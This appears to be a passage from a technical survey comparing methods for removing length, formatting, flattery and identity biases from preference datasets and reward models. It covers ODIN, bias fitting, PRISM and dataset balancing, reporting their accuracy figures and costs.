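The gains were uneven across benchmarks. For Qwen1.5 4B, the change in instruction-following score went from −0.05 points with fixed pairs to 9.11 with nine models, while the average over seven benchmarks rose by only 0.39. The other six benchmarks must have fallen by about one point on average. Using more generators doesn't require removing pairs, but it takes more compute, and stronger models can still be recognisable.

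Curci and colleagues also used the same sampling settings for every model and discarded responses that reached the length limit, so a cut-off ending couldn't identify the weaker model.

Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of models, but they didn't test the idea. If model A beat model B in 70 of 100 pairs, the builder would drop 40 of A's wins, and the models' identities would no longer predict the result. On EmoPrefer, where the more successful model lost 552 of 1,625 pairs, this would keep at most about 1,100 pairs. It could also penalise good models, just as length balancing can penalise good long answers. It can't repair a constructed dataset in which one model wrote every chosen response, because the other model has no wins to balance against.

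They also recommend strict length control, but matching lengths after collection would discard about four fifths of the EmoPrefer pairs and leave identity almost as good a cue as before. Asking for answers of similar length in the first place would waste fewer pairs.

Balancing several cues at once quickly leaves too few pairs in each group. Seven models form 21 pairings, so dividing each pairing into ten length bins would spread the 1,625 EmoPrefer pairs over 210 groups of about eight. Even if neither model pairing nor length predicted the preference, chance differences within such small groups would force the builder to drop about 27% of the pairs. Response pairs whose preference reverses when the context changes avoid this problem because they bring the accuracy of every response-only cue to 50% at once, but someone has to write the contexts.

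*Olmo 3* limited the length difference within DPO pairs for its instruction-following models. Outputs became shorter and some benchmark scores fell after DPO, but the model was better after the reinforcement learning that followed. For its reasoning models, *Olmo 3* removed chosen responses that mentioned other AI developers but left the rejected responses unfiltered. Such mentions can then occur only in rejected responses, so the filter creates a cue to the label. This cue may be useful because Olmo shouldn't claim to be another developer's model, but any other filter applied to only one side would also create a cue to the label.

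### Checking whether another cue has taken over

After any of these repairs, the builder can retrain the baselines for length, formatting, wording and identity on the new data. This takes little compute and would catch a case like the one in which balancing length left model A winning 64% of the pairs, but it can't show what a policy will do.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this limit for methods that remove one bias from a reward model. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but a different starting point for the policy. In the first, the correction succeeds. In the second, another bias changes while the true reward rises. In the third, another bias takes over and the policy gets no better. In the fourth, the correction goes too far and makes the policy worse. No score calculated on the test data can distinguish the four cases.

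The same paper surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another. Five, including the balancing studies by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't track other biases closely enough. The paper recommends starting from at least two different models and measuring the length, expressed confidence and flattery of the answers after optimisation.

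Flattery could plausibly replace length as a shortcut. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A repair that makes a reward model favour short answers could therefore also make it favour answers that tell people they were right.

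## Does corrected training work where corrected data do not?

Corrected training keeps every preference pair but changes how the reward model learns from them. For length, it has generally worked better than balancing. Two of the methods below, ODIN and bias fitting, lowered accuracy by less than one point, while balancing lowered it by three to nine points on other datasets. But a developer usually has to specify the cue in advance, and a reward model whose scores no longer correlate with length can still pick the longer answer too often.

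### A small model that absorbs the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, adapted product-of-experts training from inference datasets to reward models. A main model with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" model with 560 million score each response, and their joint score replaces the usual one in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\hat r = \mathrm{softmax}(\log r_{\text{main}} + \log r_{\text{bias}})$$

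As in the inference version, the main model learns little from pairs whose labels the small model already predicts well, and the developer discards the small model after training.

Shen and colleagues give the small model a higher learning rate and add random noise to its inputs, which blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged. These changes are meant to make length one of the few things the model can learn, without giving it any explicit information about length.

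Correcting training with a bias-only model works only if that model is weak. In a test with BLOOMZ models, the bias-only model's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, close to the main model's 67.5%. The length heuristic is right on only 53% to 58% of pairs in versions of the same Anthropic data, so the larger bias-only model must have learned much more than length. Training then discourages the main model from learning those other features too.

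The correction reduced the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA. Policies trained with the corrected reward models wrote answers 1% to 15% shorter than ordinary RLHF policies. For the model with the largest reduction, human raters gave the corrected policy a 57.5% win rate against the ordinary one, counting ties as half a win.

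### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) gives one reward model two outputs, or heads. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The Bradley-Terry loss uses their sum, and a second loss separates them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the response's length and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training examples. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. A third term pushes the two heads' weights towards orthogonality, so that they use different features of the model's internal representation. RLHF then uses only the quality score.

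The test data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people, in which the chosen response was longer in 66% of pairs. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where the longer response was chosen, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance, on pairs where the shorter one was chosen.

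These figures imply that ODIN picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human raters. This is possible even though ODIN's score has almost no correlation with length, because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. If harder questions get longer answers and lower scores, a model could prefer the longer answer to every question and still show no correlation overall.

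The policies did improve. *ODIN* compared policies at the same average answer length, because its GPT-4 judge might favour long answers. At 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies always beat the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when those had extra tuning and a length penalty. Eight students who rated answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

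ODIN's loss measures only how closely length and reward follow a straight line, but the reward in Zhao and colleagues' experiments levelled off at around 100 tokens. Their method, *bias fitting*, first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict its scores from length alone. This network is in effect a partial-input baseline for the reward model instead of the labels. Its prediction $\hat r(L)$ then enters the reward model's loss:

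$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r(L))|$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalises the reward model for scores that the network can predict. Training alternates between the reward model and the network every eight steps, so the fitted curve is updated as the reward model changes.

The table shows accuracy on Anthropic's data for reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B. The last column gives the two groups of pairs equal weight.

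| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.4% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 69.1% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |

Bias fitting has the lowest overall accuracy, but the highest when the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs it lost are given equal weight. As with balancing, this is because the longer response won most of the test pairs, in this case 58%. A correction that loses one point on those pairs has to gain about 1.4 points on the others to break even. Bias fitting lost 7.1 points and gained 8.8, but it needed to gain 9.8. A developer who keeps whichever reward model scores highest on such a test set is therefore partly selecting for length bias. With Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting beat the ordinary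 model by a larger margin at equal weight, 3.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. With Qwen, bias fitting shortened the answers from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model from 58.6% to 62.2%. ODIN's policy reached 58.9% with answers of 244 tokens.

### Several cues at once

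Ye and colleagues designed PRISM, which has no connection with the rating dataset of the same name, to correct several cues together. Its loss for a preference pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's lead and $\Phi_j$ measures cue $j$. $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar cues and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The first term therefore demands a slightly larger lead on pairs where the cues can't help. The adjustment is small, since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, which moves a 50% prediction to 47.5%. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a cue across a batch, and probably does more of the work.

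A simple program measures length and vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is a strange choice because preference data are usually meant to teach it, so penalising its correlation with the reward works against that aim.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same base model. On RM-Bench, its scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or sycophancy. But it got 90.6% of the pairs right when length and formatting favoured the better answer, and only 46.9% when they favoured the worse one. An uncorrected Skywork reward model of the same size scored 89.0% and 46.6%, so PRISM's gap was slightly larger. As with ODIN, surface features still influenced the choice despite the near-zero correlation.

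Correcting for more cues at once can also weaken the correction for each. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in a preference dataset, more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. When they added the phrase to rejected test responses, an ordinary reward model was 82.6% accurate. Correcting for the phrase alone raised accuracy to 88.6%, but correcting for length as well lowered it to 84.4%. Still, the joint correction gave the best overall score on RM-Bench.

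| Method | Cues named in advance | Accuracy split by which response is longer | Policy trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | None, but the design targets length | No | Yes, with RLHF |
| *ODIN* | Length | Yes | Yes, with RLHF |
| Zhao and colleagues | Length | Yes | Yes, with DPO |
| Ye and colleagues | Every cue, with a way to measure it | No, but by whether style favours the better answer | Yes, with DPO |

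Methods that need a list of cues are seriously limited, because a developer can't list a cue that nobody has noticed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons associated with five listed biases and acknowledges that this may not work on other biases. Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps doesn't require a list, but it targets everything in a response that predicts the label without the prompt, including real quality.

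### Comparisons between methods

Li and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons. Their own method resembles the adversarial debiasing of inference models, with a classifier that tries to detect which response is longer. They used each reward model to train policies from two starting models and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, not yet trained on preferences |
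|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Skywork, uncorrected | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.9% | 57.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66.2% | 59.3% |

The older corrections barely differed from the uncorrected reward model. Li and colleagues' method did clearly better, but they designed it, and three of the nine benchmarks account for nearly 90% of its lead over Skywork on the first starting model. The method lowered the correlation between length and reward only from 0.53 to 0.47, so removing length bias may not explain the gains.

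ODIN has performed worse when other teams tested it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to reproduce it. Bu and colleagues found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, although its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). In Kim and colleagues' test, ODIN's length-adjusted win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected policy and 17.0% for the starting model. This second result is weak evidence about the method, because an RLHF run that ends below its starting point may have failed.

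Li and colleagues also compared corrected training with deletion. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and added pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, always labelling the formatted one as chosen. Pairs that differed only in bold text made up 0.7% of the data, and pairs that differed only in lists made up 1.4%.

| Training | Bold version wins | List version wins | RewardBench, average of four parts |
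|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Biased pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

Both repairs removed the bias, but deletion lowered the RewardBench score by six points, while corrected training raised it by four. That drop is suspiciously large. The planted pairs were only about 2% of the data and their labels were meaningless, so removing them should have done little harm. Perhaps the filter also removed ordinary pairs with useful formatting.

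A shortcut can strongly affect a reward model even if it barely raises the accuracy of a partial-input baseline. If bold text were otherwise unrelated to the labels, the planted pairs would raise the accuracy of a bold-text baseline from 50% to only about 50.4%. Yet the ordinary reward model trained on them chose the bold version 89% of the time.

### Removing quality along with the cue

All four methods can remove real quality if it varies with the cue. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. The ODIN-style test on EmoPrefer had the same problem, with generator identity as the cue.

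Bu and colleagues designed their method to preserve legitimate uses of length. Like ODIN, it has two heads, but it keeps the length score and learns to weight it according to the prompt. In their test, GPT-4o preferred answers from the policy trained with this method 37% of the time and answers from the uncorrected policy 28% of the time. The corrected policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261.

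The strength of the correction matters too. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) rewarded a policy with scores from a critic, a model that estimates how well an answer will turn out. Longer answers in the critic's training data were correct less often, so part of the link between length and score was useful information. The policy's answers became 35% shorter with no correction, but with the full correction they became 34% longer and ran into the length limit.

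A correction that shortens answers as intended can also make a model less accurate and more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on each token. At the strongest setting, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, RLHF changed neither accuracy nor confidence. The penalty likely discourages the model from expressing doubt because doing so takes extra words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so testing only those would have missed the damage.

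### What each repair costs

Corrected training keeps all the pairs that balancing would discard, but it takes more computation than balancing, which needs only word counts. ODIN needs only one extra output, Shen and colleagues' method and bias fitting each need a second, smaller model during training, and PRISM needs GPT-4o to rate the responses. A developer can reuse a balanced dataset for any number of reward models, and for DPO, but has to repeat corrected training for every new model.

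Balancing the pairs also can't remove a bias that comes from something other than their imbalance. In the Skywork data that Li and colleagues used, chosen responses averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, including the prompt. An ordinary reward model trained on these data still gave longer responses higher scores on RM-Bench, although some of those responses may have deserved them.

Correcting the scores of a finished reward model takes the fewest resources. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds the direction in a model's internal representations that tracks answer length and removes its effect on the score. For one strongly biased reward model, this lowered the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested the method on five reward models by using each to pick the best of several answers. The correction improved the picks for four models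 and worsened them for the fifth.

The same study tested a correction that estimates the effect of length on reward from responses of similar length and subtracts it. Across all responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four this bias was stronger than the earlier bias toward longer ones. RLHF also compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer should measure the correlation within prompts before trusting any of these corrections.
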